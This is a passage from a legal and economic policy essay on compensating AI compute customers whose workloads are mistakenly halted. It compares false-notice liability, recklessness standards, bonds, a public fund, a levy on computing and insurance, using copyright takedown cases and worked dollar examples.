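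The defendant, Nick Steiner, never answered the suit, so the court entered a default judgment. In such cases the court generally accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true, so nobody cross-examined Steiner about his beliefs or challenged the hours claimed. The judgment shows which kinds of loss a court will count, but not how hard it would be to prove that a defendant with a lawyer knew a notice was false. It also doesn't show whether Steiner, who was living abroad, ever paid.

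Some claimants have won contested cases. In *Alper Automotive v. Day to Day Imports*, a dispute over replacement stickers for car dashboards, the claimant won at trial and on appeal. Goldman, in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, reports a finding of about 8.3 sales a day at an average profit of $8.46. At that rate, a seller would lose about $70 in profit for each day offline, so legal fees could quickly exceed the loss.

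In *Global Brothers v. Golby* (2025), a publisher won without a trial against a man who had advertised copies of its survival manual. He had sworn in a counter-notice that Shopify removed his advertisement by mistake. But in his answer to the lawsuit he admitted, as few defendants do, that he had investigated immediately after the advertisement came down and found that the books were bootlegged.

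Losing a case can be expensive. In *Digital Marketing v. McCandless*, the claimant had to pay the other side about $91,000. Since 2022, claimants have had a cheaper option in the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal, but its awards can't exceed $30,000 and defendants can opt out. The Board's *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim* states that claimants can recover only losses they can prove, and only from people living in the United States.

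### Many faulty notices, few provable lies

The small number of awards doesn't mean that senders rarely make mistakes. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million sent over six months in 2013, nearly all to Google's web search. The researchers compared each request with the page it targeted, when they could still see the page, and looked for signs of error.

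More than 28% of the takedown requests studied were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. That figure includes nearly 5% that targeted the wrong material. The rest raised other concerns, such as possible fair use or a vague description of the work. A questionable request is not necessarily invalid, and the researchers could not ask the senders what they believed.

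In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, about 70% were questionable. One person sent more than half of the sample, but over a third of the remaining requests were also questionable. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* explains that the problems with automated requests were mostly in identifying the right work, while requests from individuals and small businesses more often rested on a weak legal claim.

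These figures are old and come almost entirely from one company. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected to the reliance on one company at the time, and argued that news reports were wrong to apply the 28% to all takedown requests.

In more recent figures, for the first half of 2021, YouTube judged that more than 8% of the videos targeted through its public complaint form were the subject of abusive requests, compared with well under 1% for the tools it reserved for vetted senders. YouTube made these judgments itself, and vetted senders probably have more to lose by lying. Still, the gap suggests that a compute provider could prevent many false halt requests by checking who sends them.

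Few faulty notices can be proved to be lies, because software generates many of them. A program that matches titles can confuse a song with a film of the same name without anyone checking the result. Google was receiving about two million requests a day in 2016. If 4% had targeted the wrong material, that would have been 80,000 mistakes a day, most of which no person had considered. A claimant might show that the sender knew its software was unreliable, and one court has allowed a claim against a sender of automated notices to proceed. But knowing that some notices will be wrong is weaker evidence than knowing that a particular notice is wrong.

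Companies could use similar software to detect dangerous AI workloads and request halts automatically. A statute could require a named employee to review the evidence and sign each request. This would take a few minutes, but a customer could then question that employee about what they knew.

Copyright notices also contain a legal opinion, which makes lies harder to prove. *The Truth and the “Truthiness” About Knowing Material Misrepresentations* argues that no fair use is self-evident. It discusses a parody of a TV comedy show that Viacom had removed, and which the parody's makers called a "self evident fair use". If lawyers can disagree about every case, a sender can nearly always claim to have honestly believed that the use was infringing. A report that an AI agent copied files to particular servers is a factual claim that people can check against logs. But whether the copying was dangerous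 is a matter of opinion, and a careful liar would exaggerate the danger without inventing any facts.

### How newer laws treat bad notices

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives the target of a false notice less protection than copyright law does. Someone whose intimate image is posted without their consent can ask the platform to remove it, and the platform must do so within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must include a signature and a short statement that the image was posted without consent, according to PolicyRisk. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a platform isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. The act has no counter-notice procedure, and it doesn't let the person who posted the image sue someone who lied in a request.

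Congress had a good reason to make removal requests easy, because a victim's harm grows with every hour an image stays online. People who warn of a runaway AI system could make the same argument. But wrongly suspending a hospital supplier will usually do much more harm than wrongly removing one image, so the case for denying a remedy to a wrongly suspended customer is weaker.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill about computer-generated imitations of people's voices and faces, is much tougher on false notices. A sender who knowingly makes a material misstatement would owe $25,000 per notice or the injured party's actual losses and legal fees, whichever is greater. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June 2026, and it is not known to have become law.

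The bill would also settle the dispute in *Lenz*. It would treat a sender who fails to consider in good faith whether the imitation is unauthorized, or whether an exception applies, as having made a knowing misstatement. Users could therefore win by proving that the sender skipped the review. A sincere but poor review, like the one at the Waltham TV station, would probably still protect the sender from liability.

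Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that false counter-notices would carry the same penalty. But the bill would make counter-notices harder to send than removal demands. A user would have to sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, while the person demanding removal could sign electronically. Having to find a notary could delay an X-ray company trying to restore its service on a Saturday.

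The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period, instead of compensating the victims. In deciding whether to do so, a platform considers the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, and the harm they caused. It considers the sender's intentions only where it can identify them, so it can act without proving that the sender lied.

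Suspending a sender works best against people who send notices in bulk. It would not compensate the X-ray company, which could already have lost the hospital contract because of one false report. Ignoring a sender is also riskier when the next warning may be about a dangerous AI system. A compute provider could instead require stronger evidence from repeat offenders before acting on their notices.

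### Four false reports about the same company

Suppose four senders each ask the data center directly to stop the X-ray company's agent, and in every case the agent is only making backups.

The first sender, the honest security firm, checks the destination servers against a public list, finds no matches and reports a possible escape. The company can prove that the report was wrong and that it lost money because the provider relied on the report. But it can't prove that the firm knew the report was wrong, so it would recover nothing under section 512(f). It would also recover nothing under a recklessness standard.

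A second firm is **reckless**. Its analyst could identify the servers in ten minutes but skips the check to go home. He honestly believes that the agent is escaping, and *Rossi* would protect him if he reported only that belief. But if he writes that he has "confirmed" an escape, he knowingly makes a false statement about his own work.

A statute could use this distinction by requiring every halt request to list the checks the sender ran. Software logs would usually show whether the sender had done so. The customer would then have to prove that the sender lied about an event, which is much easier than proving a lie about a belief. This would cover many reckless senders while still requiring proof of knowledge.

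The case for damages is clearest when a **competitor lies**, reporting an escape even though it recognizes the backups. A profit motive alone wouldn't prove the lie, since competitors may be the first to notice a real fault. The X-ray company would need internal messages, or evidence that the rival had used the same backup service and knew its servers. It could demand such documents in a lawsuit, but only after describing the lie in enough detail to keep a judge from dismissing the case.

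Some competitors abuse takedown notices. In 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to rival sellers. Unlike Google, a small shop that saw only one of the notices would not have had the records to connect the accounts or the money to sue.

An **anonymous sender** may be impossible to sue, even when the notice is an obvious lie. In *Bungie v. Minor*, a video-game player angry about a takedown opened an account in the name of an employee of Bungie, the game's maker, and sent 96 false notices. Bungie identified the player, but people whose videos had disappeared would have seen only a notice that appeared to come from Bungie. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2024) includes the case among several rulings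 favorable to claimants.

American law lets copyright owners quickly unmask an alleged infringer by asking a court clerk for a subpoena. Users have no equivalent way to identify someone who sent a false notice, and the NO FAKES bill would repeat the imbalance. A compute provider should therefore verify the identity of anyone who requests a suspension before acting, unless the danger is too urgent to wait, and keep that identity on file. A judge could release it to a customer with a plausible claim.

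Some people with good information need to stay anonymous, such as an employee who discovers that their company's AI system is dangerous. They could still report to an agency, which can keep their names secret and check the evidence before ordering a halt.

| Report | Liable under a knowledge standard? | Liable under a recklessness standard? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | No | There is no fault to prove |
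| Skipped check, sincere belief | No, unless the sender lied about the check | Probably | Showing that the sender was aware of the risk |
| Competitor's lie | Yes | Yes | Obtaining internal messages |
| Anonymous lie | Yes, in theory | Yes, in theory | Finding the sender |

### Recklessness, fixed minimums and the risk of silence

A recklessness standard would make senders liable for reporting something as fact when they knew there was a serious chance it was false, or knew they had no basis for it. Judge Milan Smith argued in his partial dissent in *Lenz* that section 512(f) already works this way. Fraud law has long treated people as lying when they assert something without knowing whether it is true, and he cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision that called such a reckless statement "a false statement knowingly made." On his reading, Universal was liable because it knew it hadn't considered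 fair use.

His argument is attractive for AI halts because a provider that receives an urgent request has little time to check it, so the sender is often the only person who can. Loren made a similar point about copyright, where material comes down before any neutral person assesses the claim. She wanted courts to take misrepresentation claims seriously enough to deter abuse. If a rule punishes only knowingly false notices, a security firm can benefit from not looking closely. Punishing recklessness as well gives the firm a reason to spend ten minutes identifying the servers.

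The main argument for **fixed minimum damages** is that suing is expensive. In the earlier bond example, the X-ray company's wasted computing came to $12,000. The lawyers in *Automattic* cost almost twice that, even though nobody contested the case. If the company couldn't prove further losses, few lawyers would take a contested case for a share of $12,000. A minimum of $25,000, as in the NO FAKES bill, would help, and also awarding legal fees would help more.

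The drafters would have to choose carefully whether the minimum applies per notice or per customer. If one false notice got 200 customers suspended, $25,000 per notice would come to $125 for each customer, while $25,000 per customer would total $5 million. The larger sum may suit a company that deliberately shut down its rivals, but it would ruin a graduate student who sent one careless email.

Opponents would reply that either change could silence people with good-faith warnings. Early evidence of an AI emergency will usually be incomplete, and every honest sender will know they might be wrong. If no harm occurs, a judge might later call that awareness recklessness. Senders also have little to gain from speaking up, because the benefits of stopping a dangerous system go to everyone else. A firm's lawyers might reasonably tell its analysts to say nothing until they are certain, and by then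 the agent could have spread.

Careful drafting can answer part of this objection. A sender who writes "we see unusual copying and have not ruled out backups" has told the truth and should be safe under either standard. Recklessness should require awareness of a serious risk that a particular statement was false, and the law should take into account how much time the sender had. But even under a well-drafted rule, a frightened researcher may not realize they are protected, and defending a lawsuit costs money even if the researcher wins.

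Copyright law offers little evidence on how many warnings liability would deter. Google received a few dozen takedown notices in 2008 and about two million requests a day in 2016, so section 512(f) did not discourage senders. But those senders were liable only for knowingly false notices, rarely had to pay, and had a commercial interest in sending more. A researcher who reports a dangerous AI system may have no such interest.

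The standard for liability could depend on who receives the report. Reports to an agency should create liability only for knowing lies, because officials can question the sender and decide whether to act. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a federal crime, though a prosecution may not compensate the customer. Requests sent directly to a provider could also carry liability for recklessness, since they may stop a business before anyone else has examined the evidence. Fixed minimum damages should apply only to deliberate lies, so a reckless sender would owe only the customer's proven losses, perhaps up to a cap. An unsure researcher could avoid that risk by reporting to the agency instead.

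## Economic theory and one mistaken halt under each design

A rule about who pays for mistaken halts also affects how many halts occur. A security firm that might owe millions will check its evidence more carefully, but it may also fail to report a real danger. Economists and legal scholars have modeled the same problem in land seizures and court injunctions. Their models show the direction in which a payment rule changes each party's behavior, and a worked example shows how much one customer would recover.

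### When a halt is worth the risk

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a halt would avert if it is, and L the loss that the halt would cause if the workload is harmless. The halt is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

pH > (1 − p)L

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI agent is about to cause $1 billion of damage, and that halting a harmless agent would cost $10 million. The expected benefit of a halt is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. The expected cost is 95% of $10 million, or $9.5 million, so the agency should order the halt.

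The agency will probably be wrong, though. If it ordered a hundred halts on evidence like this, it could expect to stop five real dangers and avert $5 billion of harm. The other 95 halts would be mistaken and would cost $950 million. A large number of compensation payments would therefore not prove that officials were careless, because many halts would be mistaken even if they did their jobs perfectly.

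The answer depends on numbers that nobody will know during the emergency. With these values of H and L, a halt is worthwhile if p is above about 1%. At 0.5%, the expected benefit falls to $5 million and the expected cost rises to $9.95 million. Few officials could tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance, so the formula is more useful for comparing payment rules than for deciding whether to halt a particular workload.

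Judges have a similar formula for preliminary injunctions. Brooks (2016), in *Interlocutory Remedies*, credits it to the legal scholar John Leubsdorf and notes that Judge Posner later adopted it. Their version counts only the harm that damages will not repair afterward. In a compute statute, L should instead include the whole loss, whoever ends up paying for it. Otherwise, if a public fund promised to pay customers in full, they would have no uncompensated loss, the right-hand side would fall to zero, and a judge could approve a halt on the slightest suspicion, even though the computing would still be wasted and taxpayers would bear the loss.

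### What makes an agency careful

An agency that owes nothing for its mistakes might order a halt even at 0.5%, because the public would blame it for a disaster, while someone else would bear the $10 million loss.

Compensation could correct this, but economists do not assume that it should. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) found that paying landowners nothing is efficient if the government's decision to take land does not depend on how they use it. Full payment would encourage people to build on land that the government may soon need. If the owners' choices do affect the decision, neither full payment nor zero payment is generally efficient. AI halts fit the second case better, because a customer's own settings can make a harmless workload look dangerous, as the X-ray company's backups did.

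Blume and colleagues also recognized that officials may suffer from "fiscal illusion," overlooking costs that fall outside their own budget. Additional compensation may then be needed to make them consider those costs. In the 0.5% example, an agency that had to pay for mistakes would consider the expected cost of $9.95 million and might leave the workload running.

But requiring the agency to pay can also make it too reluctant to order halts, as critics of the old pesticide law warned. Its accounts include the compensation it pays but not the disasters it prevents, so an agency that cared only about its budget would never order a halt, even at 5%.

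Real officials care about other things too, so it is doubtful that payments affect an agency as they would a company. An agency has no profit to lose when it pays damages, and its leaders answer to voters and politicians. A disaster could end an official's career, while a $10 million payment from the national treasury might get little attention. Compensation could even make careless halts easier, because it placates the company most likely to complain. But money spent on compensation is unavailable to other programs, whose supporters may complain instead.

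There may be better ways to make a halt burdensome for the people who order it. Stephenson (2008) argued in *The Price of Public Action* that courts can protect constitutional rights by making questionable policies harder for the government to enact. This can work better than judging the policy directly if the government knows more about its effects than the court does. An agency may similarly have intelligence about an AI system that a judge can't assess. If ordering a halt takes real effort, the agency's willingness to go ahead is some evidence that it believes the danger is serious. A statute could require a senior official to sign each order and explain any mistaken one to a legislative committee in person. This would burden the official with work and embarrassment without taking money from the agency's safety work. In an emergency, the order should still take no more than a few minutes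 to sign.

### Whether compensated customers stop preparing

A promise of compensation gives customers less reason to save their work often or keep a spare copy of their systems.

Suppose the X-ray company has a 5% chance each year of a mistaken halt that would cost it $300,000. A standby system costing $6,000 a year would cut that loss to $100,000. The standby would save the company $200,000 in a halt, or an average of $10,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If a fund paid the company's whole loss, the company would save nothing by buying the standby. If the fund paid 80%, the company would save only $2,000 a year on average and still would not buy it. The company would buy the standby only if the fund paid less than 40%.

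Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like any other business risk. A shop gets no compensation when its customers' tastes change, so it has a reason to plan for that. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, modeled people choosing how much to invest and how much insurance to buy. A person who buys more insurance pays a higher premium, which reflects the extra risks that insured people take. People pay no such premium for government relief. Taxpayers cover the cost of the extra risks, so people take more of them. In the model the best amount of relief is zero, even if private insurance works imperfectly. Partial relief doesn't solve the problem, because people buy insurance on top of it.

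The X-ray company might answer that it can't buy this insurance. Masur and Nash (2010) agree that private insurers won't be able to provide adequate cover against changes in the law, because they can't work out what to charge. They conclude that relief must come from government. Shavell (2024) notes that earlier writers on both legal change and government takings had observed that such insurance does not exist. Unlike a new law, a halt order affects one customer at a time, so an insurer might eventually collect enough cases to set a price, but there are too few so far.

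Miceli's *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (2007) presents a model in which the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. In that model, however, the landowners themselves authorize the government to acquire land. Customers do not authorize halts of their own computing, so the model gives little reason to expect the same result here.

Kaplow also recognized that investors who own small pieces of many companies have little need for insurance. A large AI developer's shareholders can absorb the loss of a weekend's computing because they hold other investments, but the X-ray company's owners may have most of their savings in that one business. This is a reason to cap each customer's compensation, so that more of the fund's money goes to small companies.

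A cap alone doesn't give small companies a reason to prepare, though. If the fund pays every loss up to $1 million, a company that expects to lose $300,000 has no reason to buy the standby. Paying a percentage of each loss works better, because the customer always bears part of it. A fixed payment works better still because, as Kaplow observed, relief causes no distortion if its amount doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the fund paid the X-ray company $150,000 for a weekend's halt regardless of its loss, the company would keep all of the standby's $10,000 annual saving. Some customers would receive too much and others too little, but the fund could pay quickly and would reward those that had prepared.

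Not everyone accepts that efficiency should decide the matter. *Uncompensated Takings* rejects the idea that compensation for taken property is just government insurance. It argues that the government owes the owner payment as a matter of justice, even though taking the property is not wrong. The article does not extend this to every burden a government imposes. A mistaken halt falls between taking a house and changing a tax rate. It singles out one company for everyone's benefit, as taking a house does, but the company keeps its property and resumes work afterward. Someone who accepts the argument could still hold that customers should bear losses that a cheap standby would have prevented.

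### How liability screens private requests

A private requester usually knows more about its evidence than a court does, so making it pay for mistakes can discourage bad requests without a judge having to guess the odds that a request is justified. Brooks and Schwartz (2005), in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, argued that injunctions already work this way, because the person who asks for one faces both its benefits and its costs.

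In Brooks's example, a seller has promised goods that are worth $100 to the buyer and would cost $70 to supply. There is a 50% chance that a court will hold the seller to the contract. Refusing to deliver therefore costs the seller an expected $50 in damages, which is less than the $70 cost of supply, even though the goods are worth more than they cost. An injunction lets the buyer force delivery by agreeing to cover the seller's $70 if the buyer later loses the case. The buyer then gets goods worth $100 at an expected cost of $35, for a net gain of $65. This is more than the $50 in expected damages, so the buyer asks for the injunction. If the goods were worth only $60, the buyer would expect $25 with the injunction and $30 without it, so the buyer would not ask. The buyer therefore asks only when the goods are worth more than they cost to supply.

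The obligation to pay screens out bad requests. Brooks explains that the bond matters only because some applicants may be unable to pay.

This works because the buyer receives the whole benefit of the goods, but most of the benefit of a warning about AI goes to other people. In the first example, suppose the security firm gains 1% of the averted harm, through protected clients and a better reputation, but would owe the whole $10 million for a mistake. It can expect to gain $0.5 million and lose $9.5 million, so it will say nothing, even though the halt would make society as a whole $40.5 million better off on average. The firm will speak up only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 50%, while the halt is worthwhile to the public at a chance of about 1%.

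Removing the firm's liability causes the opposite problem. If the firm pays only for deliberate lies, an honest report costs it nothing, so it has a reason to request a halt even when the chance of a real emergency is only 0.1%. At that probability, the expected benefit to the public is $1 million and the expected loss is almost $10 million.

A requester that receives 1% of the benefit should bear 1% of the loss from a mistaken halt. In the example, the firm would pay $100,000 for a mistake, which makes its expected charge $95,000, compared with an expected gain of $0.5 million. It would then request a halt in exactly the cases where one is worthwhile. No legislature could measure each requester's share of the benefit, but the calculation suggests that the right charge is well below the customer's full loss. If the firm instead posted a $500,000 bond that also capped its liability, it would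 request a halt only when the probability of danger was above about 4.8%, so it would report the 5% danger in the example but not one of 4%.

A bond also screens out people without money, such as a graduate student who spots a runaway agent. A letter published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) objected to a bill that would have made people post large bonds when they sued the federal government, warning that access to justice would depend on "wealth, not merit." *Preserving Preliminary Relief* (2026) likewise argues that higher bonds would put court review out of reach for vulnerable plaintiffs, and that judges should keep their discretion over the amount. Both concern suits in which a small plaintiff faces a government that can easily bear a loss, whereas the party restrained by an AI halt may itself be small. Even then, a bond would reflect the requester's wealth rather than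 its confidence.

*Remedies for Wrongfully-issued Preliminary Injunctions* argues for a different way to discourage self-interested requests, which is to make the winner of a wrongful injunction give up the resulting profit. If a rival of the X-ray company honestly requested the halt and picked up $80,000 of the company's business that weekend, it would hand over the profit on that business, while a student who gained nothing would owe nothing. The rule would discourage requests made for commercial advantage without frightening other people, but it would rarely compensate the customer in full.

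The evidence for these predictions is thin. Brooks and Schwartz say their theory accounts well for much of what courts do, although judges do not claim to be promoting efficiency. That is some support for the theory as a description of judges, but it doesn't show how applicants respond to larger bonds. There is no known field test of these payment rules for AI halts, and the 1% share in the calculations above is an assumption.

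### 1,000 accelerators for 72 hours

The differences between the designs are easier to see with a larger customer than the X-ray company. Suppose a company rents 1,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and its provider halts them all for 72 hours. Engineers later establish that there was never any danger.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, at $2.95 an hour on November 28. At a rounded price of $3, the halt wastes $216,000 of computing. If the company also suffers a consequential loss of $2 million, its total loss is $2,216,000.

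The comparison also depends on these assumptions:

- The customer must still pay its provider for the 72 hours, and no contract or insurance policy covers any of its loss.
- The government fund pays up to $1 million per customer, and only for halts that an agency orders or requests.
- A private requester must post a $500,000 bond, which is the most it can owe. Agencies are exempt.
- A false-notice claim covers the whole proven loss, but only if the sender lied.
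- The honest agency acts on its own monitoring. The honest private requester and the liar both go directly to the provider.

| Source of the halt | Government fund | Bond | False-notice claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agency | $1,000,000 (45%) | $0 | $0 |
| Honest private requester | $0 | $500,000 (23%) | $0 |
| Liar | $0 | $500,000 (23%) | Up to $2,216,000 (100%) |

No design pays in all three cases, and after an honest mistake the customer always recovers less than half of its loss. If the liar had deceived an agency instead of going to the provider, the fund would have paid $1 million, because the agency would have ordered the halt in good faith.

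The 100% in the last column is misleading, because the customer has to prove what the sender knew. Suppose the customer has a 30% chance of winning a false-notice claim, and its lawyers cost $300,000, which the liar must repay if the customer wins. The customer has a 30% chance of gaining $2,216,000 and a 70% chance of losing $300,000, so the claim is worth about $455,000 on average. The bond pays more than that and requires no proof of a lie. If claiming on the bond cost nothing, the customer would need a chance of winning above roughly 32% to prefer the false-notice claim.

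A rival might also profit by lying. If it expected to win $1 million of the customer's business, it could forfeit the $500,000 bond and still come out ahead. Under the false-notice rule it would face a 30% chance of paying $2,516,000 in damages and legal costs, or about $755,000 on average, so it would still expect a profit. Brooks describes a standard remedy from deterrence theory, which is to divide the damages by the chance that the wrongdoer will have to pay them. At 30%, that means multiplying the damages by about 3.3. The liar would then owe $7.4 million if caught, which would eliminate the expected profit. But multiplied damages would also frighten honest senders, because a court might wrongly find that they had lied, so a legislature should limit them to the clearest cases.

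**The price of computing** makes less difference than one might expect. At the $10.85 an hour that EconoTimes reported for the newer B300, the wasted fees would be $781,200, and the government fund would cover 36% of the total loss instead of 45%. For the H100 alone, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reported prices from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, which would put the fees between about $99,000 and $885,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A statute should use the price on the customer's invoice instead of an advertised rate.

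The consequential loss matters much more. If that loss were $200,000, the total would be $416,000, and either the fund or the bond, when applicable, would cover all of it. If the loss were $20 million, the fund would cover about 5% and the bond about 2.5%.

### Public payment first, then recovery from liars

A legislature could fill most of the gaps in the table by letting the fund pay for every mistaken halt, including those that private parties request. The customer would receive $1 million in all three cases. If the fund later discovered a lie, it could sue the liar for the $1 million it had paid, and the customer could sue for the remaining $1,216,000.

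The customer would no longer have to prove that someone lied before receiving any compensation. The fund would also be better at catching liars, because it would see every request and could notice if the same sender had targeted several rivals.

The statute would have to say who gets paid first if the liar cannot pay everyone. Suppose the liar has only $800,000. If the customer is paid first, it ends up with $1.8 million and the fund recovers nothing. If the fund is paid first, it recovers $800,000 and the customer keeps only its original $1 million. Paying the customer first seems fairer, since the fund exists to absorb losses that customers cannot.

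This arrangement would weaken the screening of private requests, because taxpayers would pay for a firm's honest mistakes. The fund could ask the firm for a small contribution, which would be about $22,000 in this case under the earlier 1% assumption. That is enough to make a security firm check its evidence, and the fund could waive the contribution for the student. The customer would receive the same compensation either way.

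### A levy on computing

Compute providers could finance the fund instead of taxpayers. Suppose they rent out a million accelerators in total, and the fund pays 20 customers $1 million each in an average year. A levy of $20 per accelerator per year would cover the cost. The company with 1,000 accelerators would pay about $20,000 a year, less than 0.1% of its computing bill, if its provider passed on the whole charge. With ten times as many payments, the levy would still add less than 1% to the price of an H100.

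Customers would receive the same amounts as under the taxpayer-funded version, but customers as a group would pay for them. Whether that is fair depends on who benefits from halts. AI companies create the danger and gain from public confidence that someone can stop it. The public also gains, including people who never use AI, so there is a reasonable case for splitting the cost with taxpayers.

A flat levy per accelerator also gives customers no reason to prepare, because careful and careless ones pay the same. Kaplow distinguished ordinary relief from compulsory insurance with a premium that reflects the risk. A high premium would make someone planning to build on a flood plain reconsider. The levy could work more like that premium if customers with tested standby systems paid less. But providers would have to inspect those systems, and the inspection could cost more than a $20 levy. For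 most customers it would be simpler to keep the levy flat and compensate only part of each loss.

A single order that stopped 500 customers with losses like this one would be a more serious problem, because the fund would owe $500 million. A year's levy would bring in only $20 million, enough to pay each customer $40,000. The treasury could lend the fund the rest and recover it from later levies, but providers would object to paying for years because of one official's mistake. Capping the levy would address that objection but leave taxpayers to pay the remainder.

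The levy would do nothing to correct fiscal illusion, because the agency would pay nothing. Its officials would need another reason to be careful, such as having to defend their mistakes in public.

### Insurance against halts

Customers could instead buy a policy that pays 90% of their loss from a mistaken halt. The company with 1,000 accelerators would receive $1,994,400 in all three cases, because the insurer would pay regardless of who caused the mistake. If a liar caused it, the insurer could sue the liar to recover its payment, and the customer could sue for the uninsured $221,600.

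| Arrangement | Honest agency | Honest private requester | Liar | Who pays for honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund that sues liars | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, then up to $1,216,000 more | Taxpayers |
| Levy fund that sues liars | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, then up to $1,216,000 more | Compute customers, through higher prices |
| Insurance for 90% of losses | $1,994,400 | $1,994,400 | $1,994,400, then up to $221,600 more | Insured customers, through premiums |

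Insurance looks best in this table mainly because the policy has no $1 million cap. A public fund that paid 90% of every loss would match it but would cost taxpayers much more.

Insurers might also be better than officials at getting customers to prepare. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that regulators have no general advantage in gathering information and that nobody pays them for good performance. An insurer earns more if its customers lose less. It could offer a discount for a standby system or refuse to cover a company that never tests its backups. This argument assumes that insurers compete on well-informed prices, which would take years of claims data to set.

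Without those claims, nobody knows what the policy should cost. If the company has a 1% chance of a mistaken halt each year, the insurer can expect to pay about $20,000 a year. At 0.1% it can expect to pay about $2,000, and at 5% nearly $100,000. An insurer that can't tell which chance is right will charge for the worst case or refuse to sell, the difficulty Masur and Nash describe. It would also worry about one order stopping hundreds of insured customers at once.

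The government could help by publishing records of past halts, or by agreeing to cover insurers' losses above a certain total from any one order. It could also sell the insurance itself. Kaplow regards selling insurance as fundamentally different from relief, because customers pay in advance and can learn of the risk from a high premium. But a government seller would have the same trouble setting the premium, and politicians might keep it too low.

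**A fund and insurance together** need rules about which pays first. If the insurer paid first, the fund would owe little or nothing to a customer with a policy, while an uninsured customer would receive $1 million for free. Few companies would then buy insurance. If the fund paid the first $1 million and the insurer covered the rest of the 90%, the insurer would owe $994,400, and the premium could fall by about half. More customers could afford it, but taxpayers would pay for half of the protection. The rules should also bar policies from covering the last 10%, so that every customer has some reason to keep a backup.
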